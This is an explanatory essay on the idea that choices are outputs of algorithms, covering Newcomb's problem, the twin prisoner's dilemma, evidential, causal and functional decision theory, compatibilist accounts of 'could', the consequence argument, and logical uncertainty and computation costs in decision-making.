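# Choices as the Outputs of Algorithms: Deliberation, Self-Reference and Decision Theory

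## What does it mean to call a choice the output of an algorithm?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anything that chooses between acts, ought to choose given what it believes and wants. An algorithm is a definite step-by-step method for computing something, such as long division. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that a computation runs whenever an agent deliberates, and that the agent's choice is the output of that computation, much as 12 is the output of long division for 84 and 7. The view has drawn attention mainly because of a few related puzzles in which somebody else can work out or duplicate the agent's reasoning. In those puzzles, it seems to matter a good deal whether an agent thinks of itself as choosing a bodily movement or as determining the result of a calculation.

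### Functions, algorithms and programs

Functions, algorithms and programs are different things. A function is a fixed pairing of inputs with outputs, however it is computed. Sorting is a function that pairs every list of numbers with the same numbers in order, so it pairs 3, 1, 2 with 1, 2, 3. Mergesort and quicksort are two algorithms for sorting. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Quicksort picks one number, moves the smaller numbers to its left and the larger ones to its right, then repeats this on each side. Both produce the same sorted list through different steps. A program, or source code, is an algorithm written in a particular language, and other programs can read it as text. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) uses these two sorting methods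 to illustrate the three levels. It also gives the example of a professor who teaches one algorithm and asks the students to program it at home. If they work independently, they will write many different programs.

The boundary between algorithms and programs is blurry. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise rule captures when two programs express the same algorithm. One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which a programmer can write with division or with repeated subtraction. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two, and there is even more room to disagree about whether two brains run the same algorithm.

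For a choice, the inputs are the agent's beliefs, wants and observations, and the output is an act. Two people might make the same choice in every situation they could face, one by weighing consequences and the other by following rules. They compute the same function by different algorithms. So someone who calls a choice the output of an algorithm may mean only that it is the value of a certain function, or may be making the much stronger claim that a certain series of steps produced it.

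The standard mathematical model of an algorithm is the Turing machine. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, arrived at it by thinking about a person calculating on paper. He argued that the person's next step depends only on the symbols in view and on her "state of mind", and that only finitely many such states matter. The machine likewise has a finite number of states, and it scans a tape divided into squares, one square at a time. Its program is a table of rules that gives, for each state and scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, gives an example with two states. In the first state the machine writes 0, moves right and switches to the second; there it writes 1, moves right and switches back. Started on a blank tape, it writes 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever.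 Because a table can be written as text, Turing could also design a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its tape and reproduces that machine's behaviour.

Once programs can take other programs as input, there are questions about programs that no general method can answer. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will stop on that input or run for ever. No program does this correctly in every case. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual argument. If some program H solved the problem, a programmer could use H to write a program Q that takes any program P, loops for ever if P would halt when given its own text, and halts if P would not. Given its own text, Q would halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. Many particular cases are still easy.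 For example, anyone can see that the machine writing 0, 1, 0, 1 never stops. Textbooks usually credit Turing with the proof, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that his paper never mentions halting and proves closely related results instead. Stephen Kleene published the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in his 1958 book.

### Three claims that people run together

The statement that choices are the outputs of algorithms can mean at least three things.

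1. The descriptive claim: human choice is computable. Some program, given a full enough description of a person and her situation, would return what she goes on to choose.
2. The explanatory claim: deliberating is the running of a computation. The person chooses as she does because an algorithm ran in her and returned that act.
3. The normative claim: an agent should regard its choice as an output, and should choose by working out which output would be best.

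No claim on this list entails the one after it, and even the descriptive claim has less support than people often suppose. The Church–Turing thesis, which they often cite for it, is about a narrower subject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) stresses, the thesis concerns methods that a person could carry out with paper and pencil by following exact instructions, using no insight or ingenuity. It has no bearing on what a brain does when it isn't following such a method. Whether a Turing machine could simulate every actual physical system, including brains, depends on the laws of physics. This is still an open question, partly because some physical processes may be random.

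Even if the descriptive claim is true, a program that matched all of a person's choices would leave open what steps took place in her, and whether those steps were computational at all. An astronomer's program can return the position of Mars next June, although Mars does not calculate its position. In a closer case from the same encyclopedia entry, a universal Turing machine can calculate how a system of enzymes will behave, although it cannot perform the system's basic steps, such as the binding of an enzyme to a molecule. The descriptive claim is also about a function, and many different algorithms can compute the same function. If the person could meet only finitely many situations, one of those algorithms would be a very large table listing her choice in each.

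The explanatory claim needs evidence about the steps themselves. Edge's *The Universal Algorithm For Human Decisions* gives a specific version of the claim for judgements such as whether a digit is smaller than 5. The decider accumulates evidence until the probability of one answer passes a threshold. A threshold of 0.999 means one error in a thousand, and a higher threshold takes longer to reach. Psychologists can test this account against how long people take and how often they go wrong. The essay also presents the algorithm as what "any rational creature should do", a normative claim that reaction times could not establish.

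Even if deliberation is computation, that fact alone does not favour one way of choosing over another. One program might list the physical effects of each available act and return the act with the best effects. Another, which is equally an algorithm, might compare what would be true if its own calculation returned one act or another. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, are the best-known defenders of the normative claim. On their theory, FDT, an agent should choose as if setting the output of the mathematical function its decision procedure computes. Yet they observe that the formulas of the two older theories they oppose can each be read as a step-by-step procedure that a person could follow or a programmer could build into a machine. Such a machine would choose by algorithm, but not as FDT recommends. The case for the normative claim therefore has to come from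 elsewhere, and in practice it comes from particular decision problems on which the older theories disagree.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Both older theories start from the same formula. An agent's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

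EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is the act, and the sum runs over the possible states of the world S. The rule is to choose an act with the highest total.

The difficulty lies in the word "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces it with a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so she should not study. She overlooks that studying makes her more likely to pass. Suppose passing has a utility of 100 for her, failing has a utility of 0, and the effort of studying has a utility of −10. If studying raises her chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, compared with 50 for not studying.

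Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that the agent performs it. In EDT, P(S if A) is an ordinary conditional probability, P(S and A) divided by P(A), which measures how strongly the act indicates the state. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. In CDT, P(S if A) reflects only the act's influence on the state. Both theories give the student the same advice, because studying indicates passing by helping to cause it. The two readings of P(S if A) differ when an act is a sign of something that it does nothing to produce. If a coin has an unknown bias, heads on one toss makes heads on the next more probable, but the first toss has no influence on the second.

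Newcomb's problem turns this difference into a dilemma. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in such cases has already predicted her choice. He put the million in the closed box if and only if he expected her to take that box alone. The agent knows all this except what he predicted.

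| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we treat dollars as utility, the value of one-boxing on EDT is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, because one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full. Two-boxing is equally strong evidence that the box is empty, so its value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. If the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of chooser, one-boxing has the higher value whenever he is right more than 50.05% of the time.

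CDT calculates the expected values differently, because nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. If p is her probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, because it does better in each column of the table.

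One-boxers point out that they leave with far more money. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a person who one-boxes still gives up $1,000 they could have had. Some of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, concede that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, but maintain that the act itself is irrational. They have a stronger argument from medical cases, in which some condition causes both an illness and a liking for a harmless pleasure. Giving up the pleasure would be evidence of good health but wouldn't improve it, and most people see no point in giving it up. For a causal theorist, leaving the $1,000 behind is the same mistake. The debate continues in recent work such as *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), which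 still presents the problem as a clash of two seemingly valid arguments.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The same conflict arises without a predictor. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, with the same beliefs and way of reasoning. The agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
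|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A causal decision theorist defects because her choice has no effect in the other room, and defecting gets her 3 rather than 2 if her copy cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if her copy defects. Her copy reasons the same way, so they get 1 each. An evidential decision theorist expects her copy to make the same choice she does, so she values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1. She therefore cooperates, and so does her copy.

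Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, and David Lewis in 1979, noticed that the prisoner's dilemma against a copy is a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent gets 2 if her copy cooperates, plus 1 if she defects. In Newcomb's problem she gets $1,000,000 if the box is full, plus $1,000 if she takes both boxes. In each case a large prize depends on something she cannot influence, and a smaller bonus depends on her act alone. The bonus is proportionally larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 make it half the size of the prize. The evidential argument therefore favors cooperating only if the players' choices match more than 75% of the time, as those of exact copies easily would.

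Neither evidential nor causal decision theory needs to explain why the two acts match. The evidential calculation needs only the statistics, and the causal one needs only the fact that the agent has no influence on the box or the other room. When the other player is a copy of the agent, the acts match because the same algorithm runs twice on the same input and, unless chance is involved, must return the same act both times. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who reads one display knows what is on the other. If the agent's choice is the result of a calculation in this sense, then what the calculation returns determines both players' acts. The agent can therefore ignore the outcomes worth 3 and 0, in which the players act differently, and compare only 2 for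 mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection. This gives her a reason to cooperate that does not depend on treating her own act as good news.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor models how the agent reasons, because something close to a copy of her deliberation then ran before she entered the room. But the problem as usually told does not specify the predictor's method. He might instead rely on her age, or on how people from her town tend to choose, and still be right 99% of the time. In that case, only she has run her reasoning. Although the EDT and CDT calculations above are the same for both predictors, the algorithmic description fits only the one who models her.

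A causal decision theorist can accept everything here about copies and still defect. She agrees that both players will do the same thing but denies that this gives either a reason to cooperate, since defecting yields 1 more whatever the copy does. The comparison with calculators raises a worry for those who favor cooperating, because a calculator has no control over what 6288 + 1048 equals.

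## If the program is fixed, is there anything left to decide?

A calculator working out 6288 + 1048 never considers any answer except 7336. A program that makes choices does consider alternatives. Here is a short one, for a car that has to cross a river:

```
options = [bridge, tunnel]
for each option: minutes[option] = estimate(option)
return the option with the fewest minutes
```

Suppose the estimates are 20 minutes for the bridge and 35 for the tunnel. The program returns "bridge", and it will do so every time it runs on the same data. Could it have returned "tunnel"?

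With that code and data, the program could not have produced any other result. An accident on the bridge would have raised the first estimate and changed the result, but the input would then have been different, just as a thermostat would have turned the heating on in a colder room. A person who says she could have taken the tunnel, however, usually means she could have taken it that morning, in exactly the same traffic.

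Philosophers have long argued about whether people can truly say this. Determinism is the thesis that earlier conditions and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines compatibilists as those who hold that determinism does not rule out free will, and incompatibilists as those who deny this. The car's program is a good test case because anyone can read its three lines and check whether they satisfy a given compatibilist definition of "could".

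### What compatibilists take an option to be

The computer scientist John McCarthy wanted robots to reason about what they can do, so he needed a definition of "can" that applies to deterministic machines. He first published one in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). The paper treats the world as a set of connected automata, simple machines that each have a state and exchange signals. Its definition of "can" replaces one automaton's outputs with signals from outside the system. If some sequence of those signals would bring about a result, the automaton can bring it about, even if it will actually send different signals.

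McCarthy (2000) describes three automata that all start in state 0. At each tick, automaton 2 adds to its state the signal from automaton 1 plus twice the signal from automaton 3. Automaton 1 sends a 2 at the first tick and a 1 at every tick after that, while automaton 3 always sends 0. Automaton 2 therefore goes from state 0 to state 2 and never enters state 1. If automaton 1 had sent a 1 first, automaton 2 would have entered state 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, but won't. Automaton 3 can't, because the initial 2 from automaton 1 takes automaton 2 past state 1 whatever automaton 3 sends.

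By this test, the car's program could have returned "tunnel", since putting that word on its output line would send the car to the tunnel. An option is any output that the agent's position in the world lets it send, whatever its inner workings. This has odd results for people, which depend on what we count as their outputs. If we count the movements of a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we count the nerve signals to his muscles instead, he can't make that jump, but he can still ride a unicycle without ever having learned. McCarthy also imagines counting the outputs of an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain. The man then can't dial the president's secret number, because he doesn't know it. If we move the boundary inward far enough, people can do only what they actually do. McCarthy thinks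 several of these senses of "can" are useful and none is the single right one. An incompatibilist will ask why the innermost boundary isn't the one that matters for freedom.

McCarthy's later paper, *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), places the options inside the agent. It divides a chooser into a part that works out the available acts and their consequences, and a part that picks the act with the preferred consequences. The first part uses a theory that gives the result of each act but leaves open which act will occur. In McCarthy's example, a greedy man called John will have $2 million if he does one thing and $1 million if he does another. Adding the rule that John does whatever leads to the situation he prefers makes the theory deterministic and implies that he takes the $2 million. On this account, an option is one of the acts the theory covers before that rule is added.

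It follows that two programs can behave identically although only one of them has options. A tic-tac-toe program that compares the consequences of its moves has options, but one that looks up each position in a table does not, even if the two always make the same moves. Whether a program has options therefore depends on its algorithm, not just on the function it computes. McCarthy thought that experiments could detect the difference in animals. He proposed letting an ape choose which way to push a prize through six baffles, each of which deflects it left or right, giving 64 possible arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them got the other 32 right without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that it was predicting the prize's path.

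Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, gives a similar account and uses it to explain why choices feel open. Early planning programs searched for a route from a starting state to a goal by listing the states they knew how to reach. If Berkeley is reachable from San Francisco and San Francisco from San Jose, then Berkeley is reachable from San Jose. The agent's basic actions have to be labeled reachable from the start, or the search could not begin. Yudkowsky proposes that human brains run a similar search, and that "I could do it" is how the label "reachable" feels from the inside. A man can therefore truly say that he could jump off a cliff, meaning that he would if he wanted to, even if his brain works in a way that means he will never want to. People go wrong when they mistake a label in their own search for a feature of the world, and then find that they cannot fit it into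 physics.

Yudkowsky also claims that nobody can write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can output. Taken literally, this is false, because the one-line program "return bridge" does that. But unless the writer was lucky, somebody had to compare the routes before writing that line. The comparison takes work, and the program doesn't have the result until that work is done. The physicist Seth Lloyd has proved theorems about this limit on self-prediction.

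Suppose there is also a ferry, which the programmer left off the list. By McCarthy's earlier test, the car could have taken it, because the word "ferry" on the output line would have sent the car there. On his later account, and on Yudkowsky's, the ferry was never an option. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this difficulty in a comment on Yudkowsky's post: people's internal algorithms may never list many of the things they could do. A driver who has forgotten about the ferry could still take it in an ordinary sense of "could", which is missing from an account limited to the options on her mental list.

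Daniel Dennett argues that determinism does not imply inevitability. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A deterministic rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and the number of its neighbours that are on, yet people have built patterns in the grid that dodge or destroy whatever would damage them. *Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward, 2006) sets out his argument as follows. Some deterministic worlds contain things that avoid harms, and whatever something avoids must have been avoidable, so not everything in those worlds is inevitable.

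Steward objects that only events that happen could be inevitable. If a woman dodges a baseball, an incompatibilist can agree that the blow was avoidable and still say that the dodge was inevitable. Dennett therefore also needs to claim that the blow could have happened. In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, Taylor and Dennett (2010) give an account of such claims, using the example of the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in conditions precisely as they were. On their account, he could have holed it if he does so in some possible worlds very similar to the actual one. The set of worlds must not be too wide, or a hopeless golfer would count as able to hole the putt because he does so in worlds where he has had years of lessons. But they see no good reason to restrict the set to worlds identical to ours just before the putt.

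Chess programs provide many similar cases. A program that uses pseudo-random numbers plays a series of different games, but restarting the computer would produce exactly the same series, as Taylor and Dennett observe in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*. What the program does in the other games is evidence of what it could have done in this one. An option, then, is something the agent does in some sufficiently similar situation. By this standard the tunnel was a remote option for the car, because small changes in traffic would not have made up the 15-minute difference. If the estimates had been 20 and 21 minutes, it would have been a close option. Steward replies that "could" in this sense is compatible with there being only one possible future from the exact present state, and that single future is what worried the incompatibilist.

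McCarthy makes a different objection, that avoidance is too common to explain choice. An animal that has evolved a blink reflex avoids many eye injuries without considering any alternatives. It would be making a choice if it decided whether to push through a thorn bush by weighing the benefits against the risk to its eyes. Dennett told him that he didn't think the blink reflex involved any significant free will either.

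For the computer scientist Gary Drescher, an option is an act whose consequences the agent evaluates by asking what would happen if it took that act. *Good and Real* sketches computational models of choice and of this kind of reasoning, and *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) illustrates it with an agent in a simulated world. If the agent moves right it gets some fruit, and if it moves left it falls off a cliff. The program and its starting conditions already settle that it will move right, but it does so because it worked out what would happen if it moved left. Drescher concludes that choosing is a particular kind of computation, and that the choice really takes place for the same reason that adding up a list of numbers does, even though the list has only one possible total.

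### The consequence argument

Incompatibilists can accept all these descriptions of how choosing works and still deny that choosing in this way amounts to having a choice. Their best-known argument is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen developed in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Let P be a complete description of the world at some time before anyone was born, L the laws of nature, and A a true statement about what somebody does, such as "she takes the bridge". Let N(p) mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true.

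1. N(P): nobody has a choice about the distant past.
2. N(L): nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
3. If determinism is true, P and L together entail A, and nobody has a choice about what entails what.
4. If N(p), and N(if p then q), then N(q).
5. Therefore N(A): nobody has a choice about what she does.

The same argument applies to the car. Its program had no choice about its source code, its data or the rules of the programming language, and together these entail that it outputs "bridge".

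Drescher openly rejects premise 1, as his position requires. He defines a property that the state of the universe had a billion years ago if and only if that state and the laws of physics together entail that his right hand is up now. If he wants the past to have had that property, he only has to raise his hand. Raising it doesn't change the past or cause anything in it, but he claims exactly as much choice about the property as about his hand. A defender of the argument will agree that the two go together and conclude that he has no choice about either. Drescher replies that refusing to raise his hand because the past is unalterable would needlessly forfeit something he wants. His argument depends on a theory of "what would be the case if", and he admits that he doesn't have a full one.

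On Taylor and Dennett's approach, whether premise 1 holds depends on which worlds count. If worlds with slightly different pasts count, P is false in some of them and the premise fails. If only worlds with exactly the same past and laws count, the conclusion follows, but Taylor and Dennett deny that ordinary claims about ability concern only those worlds. McCarthy's definition of "can" conflicts with premise 2 instead. Cutting an automaton's output line suspends the rule that connects its state to its signal, and that rule is a law in the automaton's small world. David Lewis defended a related position about real laws in 1981. He held that a person in a deterministic world may be able to do something even though, if she did it, some law would have been broken, and that her act itself would neither break a law nor cause one to be broken.

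Yudkowsky's "if I wanted" sense of "could" gives a reason to doubt step 4. A woman doesn't want to jump off a cliff, and wishing she wanted to wouldn't make her want to. She also has no control over the fact that she won't jump without the desire. Yet she would jump if she wanted to, so in this sense of "could" she has a choice about jumping. Incompatibilists usually respond that this is the wrong sense. Someone with a severe phobia of dogs might stroke one if she wanted to, but if she is unable to want to, it seems false that she can stroke one.

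Thomas McKay and David Johnson raised another objection to step 4 in 1996, one that doesn't involve wanting. The step implies that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". Suppose a woman leaves a fair coin untossed. She had no choice about its not landing heads, because she couldn't have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. But she did have a choice about its landing neither way, since she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and strengthened the definition of N, so that nobody has a choice about p only if nothing anyone could do might have made p false. Under this definition the coin case is no longer a counterexample, and the remaining disagreement is about the premises concerning the past and the laws.

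The consequence argument threatens the normative claim, since there seems little point in advising someone to pick the best output if she has no choice about the output. It doesn't threaten the descriptive claim that a program could return a person's choices, or the explanatory claim that a computation in her produces them. Drescher answers that deliberation isn't futile just because outcomes are unalterable. An agent that compares consequences will do better than one that acts at random or gives up because the future is settled. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, makes the same point about a cartoon character who reasons that humans are "moist robots" and should therefore relax and let things happen. Dennett agrees that humans are moist robots but rejects the advice. Better decision procedures produce better results even in a deterministic world, which is enough to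 justify recommending one over another, but doesn't show that anyone deserves blame for running a bad one.

Blum and Blum (2022) take a position between the two camps in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*. They concede that a deterministic being cannot have free will as people typically understand it, but hold that it can rightly and firmly believe in its own free will. Presumably the belief can be right only if it is about something weaker than the usual notion.

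### Denying that human choice is computable

Everything so far assumes that some program could do what a person does. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem of Kurt Gödel that no program could, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Gödel proved that if a program can list a set of axioms, and the axioms are consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, then some true sentence G cannot be proved from them. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, gives the basic form of the argument. If my mind is equivalent to a Turing machine, then a program could list all the mathematical sentences I accept. I can use Gödel's proof to construct a G that does not follow from those sentences. But I can see that G is true, so it is one of the sentences I accept. Hence my mind is not equivalent to a Turing machine.

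The standard reply is that Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if the axioms are consistent. To conclude that G is true, I would have to know exactly which mathematical sentences I accept and that they are consistent with one another. People's past mistakes give little reason for such confidence. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built his life's work on axioms that Bertrand Russell showed to be contradictory. I can safely prove only the conditional statement, and a machine can prove that too.

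The textbook adds a further difficulty, the Knower Paradox, which concerns a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". If I knew it, it would be true, and so I would not know it. Therefore I don't know it. But that is what the sentence states, so I have just proved it and apparently do know it. This contradiction arises without assuming that minds are machines. The argument against mechanism also depends on my coming to know a sentence by following a proof about the limits of my own knowledge, so that step is suspect whether or not I am a machine.

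If Lucas and Penrose were right, the descriptive claim would be false for at least some mathematical judgements. The explanatory claim would also be false for those judgements, because no algorithm could produce them if no program could return them. But a further argument would be needed to show that choosing between a bridge and a tunnel is beyond computation too.

Aaronson's proposal concerns whether a brain can be copied well enough to predict a person's choices. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes a game he devised in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer model of her brain, and tries to tell which is which. The size of the smallest program that reproduces her answers measures how unpredictable she is. Building the model requires scanning her brain, and quantum mechanics forbids perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. If her choices sometimes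 depend on microscopic details of that kind, no scan could capture everything that matters. This requires only that the brain amplify small quantum events into differences in behaviour, not that it be a quantum computer. Whether it does so often enough to matter is an open empirical question, and if the brain works mostly by classical physics, a good scan would be enough to predict most decisions.

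This threatens the descriptive claim because nobody could obtain the "full enough description" it requires. It also threatens the puzzles about perfect predictors and exact copies, at least when the agent is human. It has less bearing on freedom. Aaronson himself grants that being predictable is not the same as being unfree, and the article gives the example of a toddler who answers "no" to every question. A very short program would reproduce her answers, even though she says "no" to exercise her will.

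John Searle objects to the explanatory claim. In *Rationality in Action* (2001) he argues that when a person deliberates, she does not experience her beliefs and desires as sufficient to produce a decision. He calls the space between reasons and decision "the gap". A voter may have several good reasons to support a candidate and act on only one of them, and the reasons themselves do not determine which one. Someone may also judge one course best and knowingly take another. Searle thinks that explaining this requires a self that acts on reasons, and he contrasts ordinary decisions with those of an addict, whose craving leaves no gap. In the car's program, by contrast, the estimates and the last line of code are together sufficient for the result.

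Searle allows that the gap might be an illusion. If the brain is deterministic, its states suffice for each decision, even though the person's experience suggests otherwise. He finds it hard to believe that evolution would have produced such an elaborate experience of choosing if it made no difference to what people do. But on Yudkowsky's account the experience has a function, because a search must treat several acts as available to compare them. The gap is therefore weak evidence against the explanatory claim. Someone who introspected partway through a deterministic computation would also find reasons without a decision, because the computation would not yet have produced one.

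## How should an agent decide when deciding takes computation?

Suppose the car choosing between the 20-minute bridge and the 35-minute tunnel waits at the junction for 20 minutes while its program runs the estimates. The program then returns "bridge", the faster route, but the car reaches the far side 5 minutes later than if it had driven straight into the tunnel. The expected utility formula leaves out this kind of loss because it treats the agent as if she could know the value of every act immediately.

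Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, saw the difficulty. In 1967 he considered a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether anyone could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) starts from this remark.

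### Logical omniscience and logical uncertainty

Savage's problem comes from an assumption called logical omniscience, that an agent knows every logical consequence of what she knows. According to *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), Jaakko Hintikka identified the problem of logical omniscience in 1962. It arises from a common way of modelling knowledge, which Halpern and Pucella describe in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. In this model, an agent knows a fact if it is true in all the worlds she considers possible. Since mathematical truths hold in every possible world, she counts as knowing all of them, however hard they are to prove.

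The laws of probability have the same effect. One law is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply it to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, everything implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, she must give it probability 0. Either way she cannot give it 10%, the sensible figure for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

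No real reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few could name the prime factors of 1591 if asked. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains the gap by treating such knowledge as knowing how to find an answer. Someone can know a fast method for multiplying without knowing one for factoring.

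More computing power would not remove the problem entirely. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, such as arithmetic. A program that computed such an assignment would give probability 1 to every statement the axioms prove and 0 to every statement they refute. It could therefore separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which no program can do in every case, for much the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem.

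Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that logic or calculation already settles. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who knows a computer's program but hasn't seen its output. She can work out the output by thinking alone if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, but not if the output depends on a coin toss.

One proposal is to apply the law about implications only once she has proved the implication, but this doesn't settle what probability she should have before then. The usual defence of the laws of probability is that a rational agent should not accept bets that guarantee a loss, but that standard is too strict here. Suppose the digit is a 7 and, before she has worked it out, she sells for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it is a 7. She is certain to lose 90 cents, even though selling the ticket was not foolish.

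Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement. They treat probabilities as the prices of such tickets in a market that opens every day, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. Their condition is that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, provided that a program can compute the trader's strategy in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. They prove that an algorithm can meet this condition. If remote digits of π are hard to predict, the probability the algorithm gives to a remote digit being 7 approaches 10%. It also learns that a calculation can't have two different results, and adjusts its probabilities accordingly before it can run the calculation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using such prices as an agent's confidence that its opponent will cooperate, while there is still no proof that it will.

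This is a theory of how confident to be partway through a calculation. It doesn't cover whether to keep calculating, and the algorithm is too inefficient for practical use.

### Paying for computation

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) treats the choice of whether to calculate as part of the decision problem. In its opening example, a player is given a large odd number and can say whether it is prime or take a safe $1. If she answers, she gets $2 for being right and loses $1,000 for being wrong. Under standard theory, she should work out the answer and collect $2, however long the number is. But most people would take the $1 if the number were long enough, because the extra dollar wouldn't be worth the effort of calculating.

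In Halpern and Pass's model, the player chooses a Turing machine instead of an act. The machine takes the number as input and returns "prime", "composite" or "safe". Her utility depends on the payoff and also on the complexity of the run, which can stand for time, memory, the size of the program or even the difficulty of thinking of it. The expected utility of a machine M is

EU(M) = Σ P(x) × U(x, M(x), C(M, x))

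where the sum runs over the possible inputs x, M(x) is the machine's output, and C(M, x) is the complexity of running M on x.

They work through a case in which the number is a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹, so it has 31 digits. A machine that takes less than 2 units of time costs nothing to run, and a slower one costs 2 units of utility. Returning the same word every time takes 1 unit of time, while testing for primality takes more than 2. About 1 in 35 odd numbers of this size is prime, so the main candidates have roughly these values:

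| Machine | Expected payoff | Running cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the number, then answer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always "composite" | −27 | 0 | −27 |
| Always "prime" | −971 | 0 | −971 |
| Always "safe" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Playing safe is best, even though the player has a method that would always give her the right answer. Testing would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $1. A free but fallible test could also beat playing safe, but with a $1,000 penalty its error rate would have to be below 1 in 1,002. A machine with just enough free computing time to divide by 3 could answer "composite" for the third of odd numbers that are multiples of 3 and "safe" for the rest. Its average payoff would be 1/3 × $2 + 2/3 × $1, or about $1.33.

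The costs are artificial, since an ordinary computer can test a 31-digit number almost instantly. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) uses a version with different payoffs and assumes that the player has no computer.

The player's best choice of machine depends on whether she picks it before or after she sees the number. Beforehand, "always safe" is best. But if the number turns out to be prime, the machine that always returns "prime" would earn her $2 at no cost, and if it is composite, the machine that always returns "composite" would. In standard theory, a plan that is best overall is also best for each possible input, because otherwise she could improve it by changing what it does for that input alone. Here, a machine that treats one number differently has to check whether it has received that number, and the check takes time on every input.

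The player cannot exploit this unless she knows which constant machine is right. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) represents her ignorance by adding states in which a prime number counts as composite, or a machine halts sooner than it really would. Philosophers call these impossible worlds. By spreading her probability over them, she can be 60% confident that a number is prime, and her logical uncertainty enters the formula in the same way as uncertainty about the weather. The model doesn't specify how she should arrive at the 60%.

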